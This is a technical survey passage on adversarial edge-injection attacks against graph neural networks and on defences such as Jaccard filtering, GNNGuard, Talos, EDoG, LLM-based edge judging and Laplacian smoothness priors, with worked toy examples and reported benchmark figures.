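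A GCN needs nodes of the same class to have similar neighbourhoods and nodes of different classes to have different ones, but it doesn't need neighbours to share a class. In an extreme case, all nodes in one class have feature 0, all nodes in the other have feature 1, and every edge joins nodes of different classes. If the model averages over neighbours alone, the two classes swap values and remain perfectly separate.

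To test this explanation, Ma and colleagues replaced a growing share of the patterned edges with random cross-class ones. With 40% random edges, accuracy on Cora still recovered after its initial fall. With a much larger random share, accuracy kept falling because the classes' neighbourhoods became indistinguishable.

This recovery is of little use to a defender on a citation network, because it takes far more edges than an attacker would add. Lowering h from 0.81 to 0.25 requires about 12,000 new cross-class edges, more than twice Cora's original number, while a 5% budget allows about 270. When few edges had been added, both kinds lowered accuracy, because even the patterned ones acted as noise in the existing neighbourhoods. At realistic budgets, then, a typical added cross-class edge does some harm to accuracy on a homophilous graph, but usually not much.

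### From classes to features

A defender who cannot see the classes must rely on harmful edges also standing out in the features. They necessarily do if the features encode only the class, as in Theorem 1. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2022) state this as a proposition in *Exploring High-Order Structure for Robust Graph Structure Learning*, using the same class-coded features as Zhu and colleagues.

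For each node, they average the squared distance between its features and those of its neighbours, counting the node as one of its own neighbours. The distance is 0 to a node of the same class and 2p² to any other. If the average runs over d̃ nodes, a share h of them in the node's own class, it equals (1 − h) · 2p². One change by the attacker turns this into

- (1 − h · d̃/(d̃ + 1)) · 2p² after adding a cross-class edge,
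- (1 − h) · d̃/(d̃ − 1) · 2p² after deleting a same-class edge.

In the toy graph, with class-coded features and p = 1, the average feature distance between node c and its neighbors starts at 0.5. Adding the edge ce raises it to 0.8, and deleting ac instead raises it to 0.67.

The result for deletions is fragile. If a node has no cross-class neighbours, h is 1 and the average stays at zero whatever the attacker deletes, so the strict increase that Yang and colleagues state requires h < 1. Real features cause a bigger problem. With the toy graph's actual word features, a's average is 0.67. Adding ae raises it to 1.25, as the proposition predicts, but deleting ab lowers it to 0.5, because b was less similar to a than a's average neighbour. A defender who watches feature differences should therefore expect to notice additions more reliably than deletions.

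Yang and colleagues call their average "feature smoothness" and say that attacks *increase* it, although a larger value means that neighbours are less alike. The sum of squared feature differences over all edges is better known as the Dirichlet energy. It is low when features are smooth, and attacks raise it. Yang and colleagues also found that the average for a whole graph grew with the share of edges the attacker had changed.

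On real data, the link between harm and feature difference is looser than in the proposition, because the attacker does not try to make features differ. As a formula, Nettack's objective is

max over wrong classes k of [Â²XW]ₖ − [Â²XW]_true,

evaluated at the target node. Features enter only through XW, the class scores that the weights W assign to each node's words. A node is useful to the attacker if its words count strongly towards a wrong class. Such a node will often have few words in common with the target, but nothing in the objective rewards that directly.

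With the toy graph's classifier from the first section, an attacker with one edge to add at node a has three options:

| New neighbour of a | Neighbour's score | a's average afterwards | Jaccard similarity to a |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | −2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| e | −1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| f | −1 | 0.75 | 1/4 |

Connecting a to d does the most damage, and d also has the least in common with a, so an attacker who ignores similarity still picks an edge that a filter would catch. But e and f do the same damage as each other, and f shares a word with a. If a filter deleted every edge with zero similarity, the attacker could switch to f and lose only the difference between 0.5 and 0.75.

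*Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* gives evidence that attacks not designed to avoid detection connect their targets to nodes with dissimilar features. It compares the Jaccard similarity between target nodes and their neighbours before and after an attack, using Cora-ML nodes that a GCN classified correctly with high confidence. After the attack, far more of the neighbours had low similarity to the target. In the example of node 200, Nettack could change both features and edges, but it changed no features and added edges to two papers that shared no words with the target.

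Feature difference may also help the attacker directly. Liu and colleagues argue that a GCN is a poor surrogate for planning attacks, because averaging blurs the differences between nodes that an attacker could exploit. Their surrogate also passes each node's raw features through without averaging them. On Cora-ML, the resulting attack reduced a GCN's accuracy to 68.2%, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier attack they tested. The new surrogate differs in other ways, including an extra normalisation step, so raw features may not account for all of the improvement.

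Attackers can still join nodes of different classes when a defender filters edges by feature similarity. Mujkanovic and colleagues designed attacks against a GCN that first deletes edges between nodes with low Jaccard similarity. The edges these attacks changed had the same homophily as those changed in attacks on an undefended GCN, so the attacks were still joining nodes of different classes.

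## Scoring single edges by feature similarity

Attacks not designed to evade detection mostly connect nodes with dissimilar features. The simplest defence therefore scores each edge by the feature similarity of its two nodes and removes the lowest-scoring edges. This works well only if few clean edges score as low as the injected ones (premise 4 of the detection argument).

### One cut before training

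*Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* introduced the best-known filter of this kind, which later papers call GCN-Jaccard. It has four steps:

1. Compute the Jaccard similarity of the two word lists at the ends of every edge.
2. Mark each edge whose similarity is at or below a threshold. The original experiments used a threshold of 0, which marks only edges whose ends have no word in common.
3. Delete all marked edges at once.
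4. Train an ordinary GCN on the remaining graph.

The cut comes before training, so it also protects the learned weights, which is where Metattack does most of its damage.

In the toy graph with the injected edge ae, only ae has a similarity of zero, so a threshold of 0 deletes only that edge and returns the scores of a and e to 1.33 and −1.33. If the attacker also added be and ce, which would bring e's score to zero, the same threshold would delete them too. But if the attacker links a to f instead, the similarity is 1/4 and a threshold of 0 does not delete the edge. Raising the threshold to 1/4 would delete it and keep every genuine edge, because the lowest similarity among those is 1/3, but real graphs have no such gap between injected and genuine edges.

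The idea of deleting edges below a fixed similarity cutoff came from an experiment with learned edge weights. Nettack attacked the Cora-ML node that a GCN classified most confidently, and the GCN then misclassified it with a confidence of 0.998. The GCN was then retrained, with the weight of every edge learned along with its other parameters. It classified the node correctly again, with a confidence of 0.912, and most of the edges with low Jaccard similarity had received low weights. Deleting those edges before training seemed likely to give much the same result without the extra parameters, and it added only about 7.5 seconds to training on Cora-ML.

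The filter was tested on 40 attacked nodes: the ten that the model classified with the highest scores, the ten with the lowest, and 20 chosen at random. Under Nettack, the GCN classified one of the 40 Cora-ML nodes correctly without the filter (accuracy 0.025) and 24 with it (0.600). On Citeseer, accuracy rose from 0.025 to 0.775. The filter only partly restored the model's confidence. On the Cora-ML nodes, the average margin between the true class and the highest-scoring other class was 0.69 before the attack, −0.84 after it, and 0.24 with the filter.

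The filter seemed to barely lower accuracy on clean graphs. Accuracy on Cora-ML was 80.9% without it and 80.7% with it. However, these averages leave out every run that scored 75% or less, so they would not show whether the filter makes bad runs more common.

Deleting suspicious edges also cannot restore edges that an attack removed. In the earlier example of node 200, the filter catches both edges that Nettack added, but the edge that Nettack removed stays missing. The node had three neighbours before the attack and has only two after the repair.

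### Reweighting at every layer

GCN-Jaccard makes one final decision per edge. *GNNGUARD* (Zhang and Zitnik, 2020) proposed a defence that rescores every edge at each layer of the network and can reduce an edge's weight without removing it. The defence adds four operations to each layer.

For each edge uv, GNNGuard computes the cosine similarity s_uv between the current vectors of u and v. These vectors are the raw features in the first layer and the previous layer's outputs in later layers.

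**Normalisation.** It turns the similarities around each node u into importance weights:

α_uv = (s_uv / Σ_w s_uw) · N_u / (N_u + 1) for a neighbour v, and α_uu = 1 / (N_u + 1) for u itself,

where the sum runs over u's neighbours and N_u counts the neighbours whose similarity to u is not zero.

**Pruning.** Each edge now has two weights, α_uv and α_vu, which usually differ because u and v have different neighbours. GNNGuard uses a small learned function to turn the pair into a number between 0 and 1, and sets the edge's weight to zero if the number is below a user-chosen threshold.

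**Memory.** The final weight mixes the new value with the one from the layer before:

ω_uv(k) = β · ω_uv(k − 1) + (1 − β) · α̂_uv(k),

where k is the layer, α̂ is the weight after pruning and β is a learned number between 0 and 1. Without this step, an edge could have a large weight in one layer and none in the next, which can make training unstable.

For node a in the attacked toy graph, the cosine similarities are 0.71 to b, 0.82 to c and 0 to e. The importance weights are 0.33 for a itself, 0.31 for b, 0.36 for c and 0 for e. The weighted average of the scores is 1.33, the same as before the attack. If the attacker adds the edge af instead, the cosine similarity is 0.41 and f gets a weight of 0.16. The score of a falls to 0.93, whereas a plain average would give 0.75. GCN-Jaccard with a threshold of 0 would leave this edge at full strength, while GNNGuard reduces the harm even without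 pruning it.

Scoring edges again at later layers is less reliable because each layer blends the vectors of neighbouring nodes. After one round of plain averaging in the attacked toy graph, the cosine between a and e rises from 0 to 0.73, since each vector now contains part of the other. GNNGuard largely avoids this by blocking ae in the first layer. But if we ignore the learned weights and the nonlinearity, the cosine between a and e still reaches 0.28 after that layer, because the natural edge between c and f mixes words from the two classes. The second layer would therefore give ae a weight of about 0.10 before pruning and memory. Memory reduces this further because the edge's weight in the first layer was zero.

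The normalisation also mixes similarity with degree. If all N neighbours of a node are equally similar to it, each gets a weight of 1/(N + 1), so an edge between two nodes with 50 neighbours each will have two small weights even if the nodes are nearly identical.

Zhang and Zitnik tested their defence, GNNGuard, on 40 target nodes per graph, chosen similarly to those in the GCN-Jaccard tests. On Cora, Nettack reduced a GCN's accuracy to 0.250. GCN-Jaccard raised it to 0.525 and GNNGuard to 0.705. GCN-Jaccard's result depended heavily on which network was trained after the edges were removed. With a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, accuracy reached only 0.295.

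Zhang and Zitnik also removed parts of GNNGuard to see which ones mattered. On a large citation graph of computer science papers, the attacked GCN scored 0.235 without a defence, 0.350 with GNNGuard but no pruning, 0.405 with GNNGuard but no memory, and 0.425 with the full method. Pruning thus contributed more than memory, and much of the benefit came from deciding which edges to drop altogether. (On heterophilous graphs, Zhang and Zitnik compare the nodes' structural roles instead of their features.)

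### How many flagged edges are injected?

These accuracy figures don't show how often the filters are right about individual edges, which depends on how many edges were injected.

Suppose the graph has n clean edges and m injected ones. A filter catches a share r of the injected edges and wrongly flags a share f of the clean ones. The share of its flags that are correct, known as its precision, is

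r·m / (r·m + f·n).

The Cora graph that most attack studies use has 5,069 edges, and a 5% budget adds 253. A filter that catches 90% of the injected edges and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones would flag 228 injected edges and 507 clean ones, so only 31% of its flags would be correct. The 90% and 10% rates are illustrative, but they would be good for a detector of this kind.

The table applies the same rates to other budgets:

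| Attack on Cora | Injected edges | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five edges at one target | 5 | 4.5 | 507 | 0.9% |
| 5% budget | 253 | 228 | 507 | 31% |
| 25% budget | 1,267 | 1,140 | 507 | 69% |

For 90% of the flags to be correct at a 5% budget, the filter could wrongly flag only about 0.5% of the clean edges.

A false-alarm rate of 10% is realistic for Jaccard filtering. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Talos*, count 548 linked pairs in Cora with a Jaccard similarity below 0.01. In practice, such pairs of papers share no words, because two lists of about 20 words with even one in common score higher. If this count is for the clean graph, about 11% of Cora's edges would fail the most lenient version of the test. So premise 4 does not hold well even on the graph where similarity filters are best known.

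Low precision need not hurt accuracy much. The 507 wrongly deleted edges are spread over 2,485 papers, so the average paper loses about 0.4 of a link. A Nettack target may have three genuine neighbours and five injected ones, and deleting the five affects its prediction far more than losing one of the three. This helps explain how GCN-Jaccard could delete many clean edges with little loss of clean accuracy.

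Precision matters much more if someone acts directly on the flags. In the 5% example, a platform that suspended the accounts behind every flagged link would be wrong about seven times out of ten.

### How far the similarities overlap

Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues (2023), in *EdgePruner*, measured the overlap between clean and injected edges directly, on six graphs. They studied graph contrastive learning, which makes two randomly altered copies of a graph and trains a network, without labels, to give each node similar vectors in both. The attack, CLGA, makes the edge changes that most increase the training loss.

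On Cora, the average cosine similarity was 0.167 for clean edges and 0.029 for injected ones. On Amazon-Computers, a graph of products that customers often buy together, the averages were 0.495 and 0.297. Kato and colleagues also plotted the full distributions, in which the injected edges are concentrated at low values on Cora, Citeseer and two co-authorship graphs. On Amazon-Computers and the similar graph Amazon-Photo, they are spread more widely and are harder to tell from clean ones.

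Clean edges on Cora have an average similarity of 0.167 and a standard deviation of 0.127, so many of them also lie close to zero. Measured against the spread of the two groups, the gap between the clean and injected averages is about 1.4 standard deviations on Cora and 1.2 on Amazon-Computers. The position of the injected edges matters more in practice. They lie near the bottom of the scale on Cora, so a threshold near zero catches most of them, whereas on Amazon-Computers a defender would have to find a suitable threshold somewhere in the middle.

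EdgePruner combines feature similarity with training loss. It deletes one edge at a time, choosing the one whose removal should reduce the training loss most, and retrains the network after each deletion. In the full version, an edge is a candidate only if its cosine similarity is below a threshold, which Kato and colleagues set at 0.10 for the citation graphs and at 0.30 and 0.40 for the Amazon graphs. EdgePruner may delete up to 10% of all edges and returns the graph with the lowest loss.

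The next table gives precision, the share of deleted edges that the attack had injected. Comparing the two versions shows what feature similarity adds. GCA and ARIEL are contrastive training methods, and ARIEL also trains on an adversarially altered copy of the graph. The attack changed 10% of the edges, so deleting edges at random would give a precision of about 9% or slightly less.

| Graph | GCA, loss only | GCA, loss and features | ARIEL, loss only | ARIEL, loss and features |
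|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 26% | 50% | 29% | 12% |
| Citeseer | 18% | 63% | 3% | 81% |
| Coauthor-CS | 54% | 80% | 58% | 78% |
| Coauthor-Physics | 29% | 32% | 86% | 92% |
| Amazon-Computers | 67% | 64% | 83% | 67% |
| Amazon-Photo | 0.2% | 0.9% | 26% | 24% |

Adding the feature similarity test raised precision on Citeseer and both co-authorship graphs, sometimes greatly. On Amazon-Computers it lowered precision with both training methods, and classification accuracy was also better without it. On Cora the effect depended on the training method, which doesn't fit the pattern of the distributions. With ARIEL, the test reduced precision to 12%, barely better than chance.

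Accuracy can also rise when the filter removes almost nothing. On Amazon-Photo with GCA, the loss-only version deleted only 0.02% of the edges, yet accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 81.1% for GCA on the attacked graph. Removing injected edges can hardly explain that gain.

### Looking beyond the two ends

When an edge's two endpoints don't provide enough evidence, a detector can examine the nodes around them. Li and colleagues point out that an influencer attack can harm node A by linking its neighbour B to a dissimilar node C. A filter that checks only A's own edges would miss this. GCN-Jaccard checks every edge, including BC, but it compares only the two endpoints of each edge.

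They first tried to apply the Jaccard test to pairs of nodes further apart, cutting the weaker link between any two dissimilar nodes. But Cora has 548 dissimilar pairs of direct neighbours at a threshold of 0.01 and 44,799 dissimilar pairs three steps apart, and disconnecting all of the latter would destroy much of the graph.

Their method, Talos, instead defines a global homophily index for the whole graph:

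Hom = Σ_k αᵏ ⟨Aᵏ, J⟩ = ⟨(I − αA)⁻¹, J⟩.

J is the matrix of Jaccard similarities between all pairs of nodes. Entry (i, j) of Aᵏ is the number of k-step walks from i to j, and ⟨ , ⟩ sums the entrywise products of two matrices. The index is therefore the total similarity between connected nodes, with longer walks counting less because α is small.

An edge is suspicious if removing it would lower the index only slightly. Li and colleagues show that this decrease is approximately proportional to the edge's entry in MJM, where M = (I − αA)⁻¹. This entry adds up the similarities between all nodes near one end and all nodes near the other, giving more weight to closer nodes. Talos computes MJM once and deletes the edges with the smallest entries, and the defender chooses how many to delete. Because the entry is a sum and not an average, edges between poorly connected nodes will tend to score low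 whether or not they are genuine.

Li and colleagues found that Talos separated injected from clean edges better than Jaccard similarity did after PGD, a gradient-based attack, had changed 25% of the edges. Their main measure was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, which here is the largest gap, over all thresholds, between the share of injected edges flagged and the share of clean edges flagged.

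| Graph | KS, Jaccard | KS, Talos | Separation rate, Jaccard | Separation rate, Talos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0% | 29.8% |
| Amazon-Photo | 0.39 | 0.51 | 6.9% | 22.3% |
| Amazon-Computers | 0.38 | 0.57 | 6.5% | 27.5% |

The illustrative filter that caught 90% of injected edges with 10% false alarms would need a KS distance of at least 0.8, which neither of these scores reaches. Jaccard's KS distance is 0.46, so a Jaccard filter that wrongly flags 10% of clean edges can catch at most 56% of the injected ones. If the same distances held on Cora at a 5% budget, at most 22% of the Jaccard filter's flags would be correct, compared with at most about 28% for a Talos filter with the same false-alarm rate.

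The separation rate is the share of the injected edges' histogram that lies outside the clean edges' histogram. On Cora it was 0% for Jaccard similarity, so there were at least as many clean edges as injected ones at every level of similarity, even though the attacker's budget was a quarter of the graph's edges. At most half of the edges flagged by any Jaccard threshold could therefore have been injected.

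Better detection led to a smaller improvement in accuracy. The next table shows the percentage of Cora's test nodes that Li and colleagues' models classified correctly after Metattack.

| Edges changed | GCN, no defence | GCN-Jaccard | GNNGuard | Talos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.1 | 80.9 | 76.6 | 82.7 |
| 5% | 79.4 | 79.3 | 75.0 | 80.8 |
| 20% | 55.2 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 68.2 |
| 25% | 52.4 | 61.0 | 65.8 | 65.3 |

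Talos outperformed GCN-Jaccard by 1.5 to 4.3 points on the attacked graphs. The difference was larger on Amazon-Photo, where Talos reached 87.3% and GCN-Jaccard 82.9% after 20% of the edges were changed.

The older filters also did worse in the table than in their original papers. GCN-Jaccard lowered accuracy on the clean graph by 2.2 points, compared with 0.2 in its original paper, and made no difference at a 5% budget. GNNGuard lowered clean accuracy by 6.5 points, although Zhang and Zitnik had found it comparable to that of the unprotected models. Both filters helped a great deal when the attacker changed a fifth of the edges, but that is a very large attack. Defenders don't usually know whether anyone has attacked the graph, so the loss on clean graphs may matter as much as the gain under attack. GNNGuard was also slow, taking 47 seconds on Cora, against 1.3 for GCN-Jaccard and 0.6 for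 Talos.

### When injected edges support one another

Talos still relies on features. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *EDoG*, mostly use the structure of the graph and combine three detectors.

The first is a link predictor, a GCN trained to tell linked pairs of nodes from unlinked ones. It flags as suspicious any existing edge it scores as unlikely.

The second detector is a generative model that learns to rebuild small pieces of the graph one edge at a time. When the attacker adds few edges, most pieces contain none of them. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, more than 99% of the pieces were clean when the attacker added one edge, and more than 90% were clean when the attacker added many. The model therefore learns mainly from genuine structure and should rebuild injected edges poorly. One version cleans the training data further by first discarding the half of the edges that the link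 predictor rates least likely.

Both detectors can fail when an attacker adds many edges to one node, because the added edges make each other look more plausible. Xu and colleagues call this the "collective power of malicious edges". For example, if a paper on topic 1 has three neighbours on the same topic, one new link to a paper on topic 2 looks odd, but three such links make topic 2 look like a normal part of the neighbourhood.

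The third detector uses the mixture of classes that such an attack creates. For the two ends of every edge, it measures how many classes appear among the neighbours, how often the two most common classes occur, and how evenly the neighbours are divided among classes. It then looks for edges whose values are unusual for the graph. Since most labels are unknown, it uses classes predicted by a GNN trained on the attacked graph. Relying on these predictions carries limited risk in a targeted attack, because the detector needs the classes of the target's neighbours, which the attacker is not trying to change, and not the target's own class.

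In the toy graph, class counts do not distinguish the attacked node a from the unattacked node c. With edge ae added, node a has two neighbours in class P and one in class Q. Node c has the same mixture because of its natural edge to f.

Xu and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen injected edge gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The next table shows the detectors' AUC on Cora, grouped by the target's degree before the attack, when the attacker added edges directly to the target.

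| Detector | Degree 1–5 | Degree 5–10 | Degree 11–15 | Degree above 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative model after link-prediction filter | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Unusual class mixture | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| EDoG (combined) | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

The attacker's budget was the target's degree, so well-connected targets received many new edges. For these nodes, the generative model did worse than guessing, while the class mixture was a very good signal. For nodes with few neighbours, the generative model did better than the class mixture. EDoG averages the detectors' scores and is fairly good everywhere, but in every column one of the separate detectors did better.

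Across Cora, Citeseer and a private company's graph of transaction rules, EDoG's average AUC was 0.861 for attacks that added a single edge, 0.755 for several edges attached to the target, 0.829 for several edges placed elsewhere, and 0.728 for Metattack with a 5% budget. The Metattack AUC varied widely, from 0.97 on the company's graph to 0.69 on Cora and 0.52 on Citeseer, where the detector was little better than guessing.

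AUC doesn't depend on how rare injected edges are, so it can make a detector look more useful than it is. The illustrative filter with 90% detection and 10% false alarms has an AUC of 0.9, but only 31% of its flags are correct at a 5% budget. Xu and colleagues wanted to identify injected edges so that an investigator could trace who added them, and precision is the relevant measure for that purpose. They did not measure whether deleting the edges EDoG flags would restore a classifier's accuracy.

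### Language models that read both texts

Word overlap is a crude measure of whether two papers are related, because one may write "neural network" where the other writes "connectionist model". A language model can recognise that such terms are related, and *Can Large Language Models Improve the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses one to judge edges.

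Better text features alone reduce the damage from an attack but leave the injected edges in the graph. Zhang and colleagues first tested six existing methods that use language models to improve a GNN's node features or training. After Metattack changed 20% of the edges in Cora and Pubmed, accuracy fell by 23.1% on average for these methods and by 35.5% for an ordinary GCN.

Their own method, LLM4RGNN, asks a language model about each edge:

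1. Take a clean citation graph and attack it with Metattack, Nettack and a third method, so that the true status of each edge is known.
2. Give GPT-4 the two texts at the ends of an edge and ask for a short analysis and a relevance score from 1 (irrelevant) to 6 (directly related).
3. Keep only the answers that agree with the truth, meaning scores of 1 to 3 for injected edges and 4 to 6 for genuine ones.
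4. Use these answers to train a smaller model, such as Mistral-7B, that can run locally.
5. On a new graph, let the small model score every edge, and delete those with low scores.
6. Train a simple classifier on the small model's judgements and use it to find pairs of nodes that should be linked but are not. Add up to a fixed number of such edges per node.

The method uses a small local model to save money. Zhang and colleagues estimate that asking GPT-4 about every possible pair of papers in Pubmed would cost about $9.72 million. The local model takes half a second to about one second per edge. *Trustworthy GNNs with LLMs* (2025), a systematic review, presents the method as evidence that language models can make graph learning more robust.

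The deletion step removed 82.4% of the injected edges on average over five graphs. It did best on a large citation graph from the same domain as its training data, where it caught 95% to 97%. It caught 86% to 90% on Cora, but only 51% to 63% on Pubmed, a medical citation graph. These detection rates don't measure how many genuine edges the model also deleted. The models tested were released in 2024 or earlier, and current ones may well judge edges better.

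Zhang and colleagues also compared several language models as judges on Cora, after Metattack had added 1,053 edges. The table shows the effects of deleting edges and adding new ones separately. All models except GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been trained on GPT-4's answers.

| Judge | Injected edges left | Accuracy after deletion | Accuracy after deletion and addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 186 | 73.6% | 75.4% |
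| Llama2-7B | 156 | 78.8% | 81.0% |
| Llama2-13B | 132 | 79.0% | 81.4% |
| Llama3-8B | 107 | 79.2% | 81.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 102 | 78.7% | 81.4% |
| GPT-4 | 90 | 79.8% | 81.8% |

Mistral-7B left 54 fewer injected edges than Llama2-7B, but accuracy after deletion was the same. GPT-3.5 left only 30 more than Llama2-7B, but accuracy was about five points lower, likely because GPT-3.5 deleted more genuine edges. The count of remaining injected edges doesn't measure those deletions.

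On a clean Cora graph, the full method was nearly as accurate as a plain GCN (84.1% compared with 84.3%). Zhang and colleagues also let an attacker choose edges that the small model would rate as relevant, which is one of the attacks designed to get past similarity filters. The method needs text for every node, so it cannot be used on Polblogs or on graphs whose features are only numbers.

A defense can miss many adversarial edges and still keep its accuracy close to the clean-graph level, as LLM4RGNN did on Pubmed. After Metattack with a 20% budget, it removed 4,972 injected edges and missed about 3,770, but its accuracy was 85.0%, compared with 86.2% on the clean graph. It had also added 97,057 new edges, more than twice as many as Pubmed originally had, and these probably outweighed many of the injected edges it missed.

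## The graph Laplacian as a measure of smoothness and as a prior

The filters in the previous section evaluate edges one at a time. A defender can instead add up the feature differences over all edges and look for a version of the graph with a low total. The graph Laplacian lets the defender write this total as a short matrix expression and add it to a training objective as a penalty. The expression also follows from a probabilistic model of the features.

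### From the matrix to a sum over edges

The graph Laplacian is L = D − A, where D is the diagonal matrix of node degrees. Each diagonal entry of L is a node's degree, and each off-diagonal entry is −1 if the two nodes are linked and 0 otherwise, so every row sums to zero. In the clean toy graph, the row for node a is (2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0).

Let x be one column of the feature matrix, with one value per node. Multiplying out gives

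xᵀLx = Σ_u d_u x_u² − Σ_{u,v} A_uv x_u x_v.

The degree d_u counts the edges at u, so the first sum contributes x_u² + x_v² for each edge uv. The second sum contains each edge twice, once in each direction, and contributes 2x_u x_v. Each edge therefore contributes x_u² − 2x_u x_v + x_v² = (x_u − x_v)². Adding up all the columns gives the Dirichlet energy:

tr(XᵀLX) = Σ_{edges uv} ‖x_u − x_v‖².

Many papers include a factor of ½ on the right-hand side because their sum runs over ordered pairs and so counts each edge twice. If edges have weights, the term for edge uv is multiplied by that edge's weight.

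In the toy graph, the squared distances are 1, 1 and 2 for the edges within each class and 2 for the natural edge cf, so the energy is 10. The injected edge ae adds 3, which makes 13. In the clean total, the first and last words contribute 1 each and the two middle words contribute 4 each. The first word contributes only 1 because it appears at every node of class P and at no node of class Q, so it differs only across cf.

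The same formula works for labels. If Y holds a one-hot code of each node's class, a cross-class edge contributes 2 and a same-class edge contributes 0, so tr(YᵀLY) = 2|E|(1 − h). Label energy is therefore label homophily in another form, and feature energy is the total squared distance across edges. The Laplacian provides a way to weigh all the edges together but no new evidence about any single edge.

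The energy is a sum over edges, so it also depends on how many edges there are. Adding an edge raises it unless the two ends have identical features, and deleting an edge never raises it. An attacker who deletes genuine edges therefore makes the graph look smoother. On Polblogs, where the features of any two blogs are equally far apart, the energy is twice the number of edges.

### Low and high frequencies

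A column of X assigns one number to each node, and signal-processing researchers call this a graph signal. Just as a sound is a mixture of slow and fast vibrations, a graph signal is a mixture of patterns that change slowly or quickly from a node to its neighbours. The patterns are the eigenvectors of L. The eigenvalue λ_i is the energy of pattern i when the pattern has length 1, so

xᵀLx = Σ_i λ_i c_i²,

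where c_i is the amount of pattern i in x. A signal made mostly of low-frequency patterns has low energy.

The clean toy graph has the eigenvalues 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The pattern for 0 has the same value at every node. The pattern for 0.44 is 1 at a and b, 0.56 at c, −0.56 at f, and −1 at d and e, so the slowest non-constant pattern separates the classes. In the pattern for 4.56, c and f have large values of opposite sign, and each differs in sign from its other neighbours. After the attacker adds ae, the lowest nonzero eigenvalue rises from 0.44 to 1, because any signal that separates the classes now has to change across two edges instead of one.

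Smoothness depends on both the signal and the graph. *Learning graphs from data*, a tutorial by Dong, Thanou and colleagues (2018), gives an example of a signal whose energy is 1 on one graph and 5 on another. A defender who trusts the features can therefore use them to choose between graphs.

### Dividing by degree

Nodes with many edges contribute many terms to the energy. The normalised Laplacian, L̂ = D^(−1/2) L D^(−1/2), corrects for this by dividing each node's features by the square root of its degree:

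tr(XᵀL̂X) = Σ_{edges uv} ‖x_u/√d_u − x_v/√d_v‖².

Normalising by degree can make an edge between identical nodes rougher than an edge between nodes with no features in common. If u and v have identical features x and degrees 1 and 4, the plain energy of their edge is 0, but its normalised energy is (1 − ½)²‖x‖², a quarter of the squared norm. For two identical papers with 20 words each, that is 5. Two papers with 20 words each and none in common, both with degree 16, have a squared distance of 40 but a normalised energy of 40/16 = 2.5, half that of the identical pair.

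Johnson and Zhang (2007), in *On the Effectiveness of Laplacian Normalization for Graph Semi-supervised Learning*, found the same problem when the penalty applies to predicted labels. In their error bound, the normalised penalty includes a positive term for edges within a class whose ends have different scaling factors. They conclude that dividing by degree can make predictions worse, and their alternative scaling did better in their experiments.

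Researchers use the normalised form anyway. *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses it so that feature smoothness does not depend on node degree. *Manifold Regularization* (Belkin, Niyogi and Sindhwani, 2006) reports better theoretical guarantees and practical results that are as good or better. The normalised form also matches the model under attack. A GCN multiplies by Â, which equals I − D̃^(−1/2) L D̃^(−1/2), so each averaging step subtracts a signal's normalised Laplacian from the signal. Except for the self-loops in D̃, this is one step of gradient descent on the normalised energy.

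### The Gaussian model behind the penalty

The energy also appears in a probability distribution. Suppose that each feature column is a random draw from a Gaussian with mean zero whose precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix, is L. Egilmez, Pavez and Ortega (2016), in *Graph Learning from Data under Structural and Laplacian Constraints*, analyse this model. Given the values at all the other nodes, the expected value at a node is the average over its neighbours, and the variance is one divided by its degree. For m independent columns, the negative log-likelihood is

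−log p(X | L) = ½ tr(XᵀLX) − (m/2) log|L|₊ + constant.

Here |L|₊ is the pseudo-determinant, the product of the nonzero eigenvalues. The constant signal has eigenvalue 0, so the ordinary determinant is always zero and L has no inverse. Strictly speaking, L therefore cannot be a precision matrix. *Does the ℓ1-norm Learn a Sparse Graph under Laplacian Constrained Graphical Models?* (2020) resolves this by restricting the Gaussian to signals whose values sum to zero.

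The first term makes a graph more likely when the features vary little across its edges. This preference is called the Laplacian prior, but the name is slightly loose, because the Gaussian is a prior for the features when the graph is known and a likelihood for the graph when the features are known. A true prior over graphs is a separate factor. Egilmez and colleagues show that an exponential prior on the edge weights adds a penalty that favours sparse graphs.

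Robust training objectives usually keep the energy and drop the log-determinant. Both Jin and colleagues and Runwal, Vivek and Kumar (2022), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks using Weighted Graph Laplacian*, do so. The omission can reverse the verdict on an edge, as the toy graph shows:

| Toy graph | Energy | Pseudo-determinant | ½ energy − 2 log pseudo-determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 | 54 | −2.98 |
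| With ae | 13 | 180 | −3.89 |

A lower value in the last column means a more likely graph, so the full model prefers the attacked graph. The edge ae costs 1.5 in energy but gains 2.41 from the log-determinant. (The result depends on scale. If every edge had weight 2, the cost would double to 3, the gain would stay the same, and the clean graph would win.)

The gain is large because a and e are poorly connected. Adding an edge uv of weight 1 multiplies the pseudo-determinant by 1 + R_uv, where R_uv is the electrical resistance between u and v if every existing edge were a unit resistor. This resistance is high when only a few, long paths connect the two nodes, and between a and e it is 7/3. Cross-class edges in a homophilous graph often join such poorly connected regions, so the log-determinant tends to favor the kind of edge that attackers add. A defender therefore has some reason to omit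 it, although the usual objection is the amount of computation it requires.

The Gaussian model also fits word features badly, since they are binary and the words in a paper are not independent. Egilmez and colleagues argue that the fitted Laplacian is still the closest to the data by one measure of divergence. But a defender shouldn't read the resulting numbers as probabilities that an edge is genuine.

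### Why the energy alone gives an empty graph

When the features are fixed and the edge weights vary, deleting every edge always minimises the energy, because each term is a nonnegative weight times a squared distance and the sum cannot fall below zero. A GCN trained on the empty graph is a feature-only baseline. Normalising does not help, because the empty graph still has no terms to sum. The log-determinant would rule this solution out, since −log|L|₊ grows without limit as all the weights shrink to zero. An objective without the log-determinant needs another way to exclude the empty graph.

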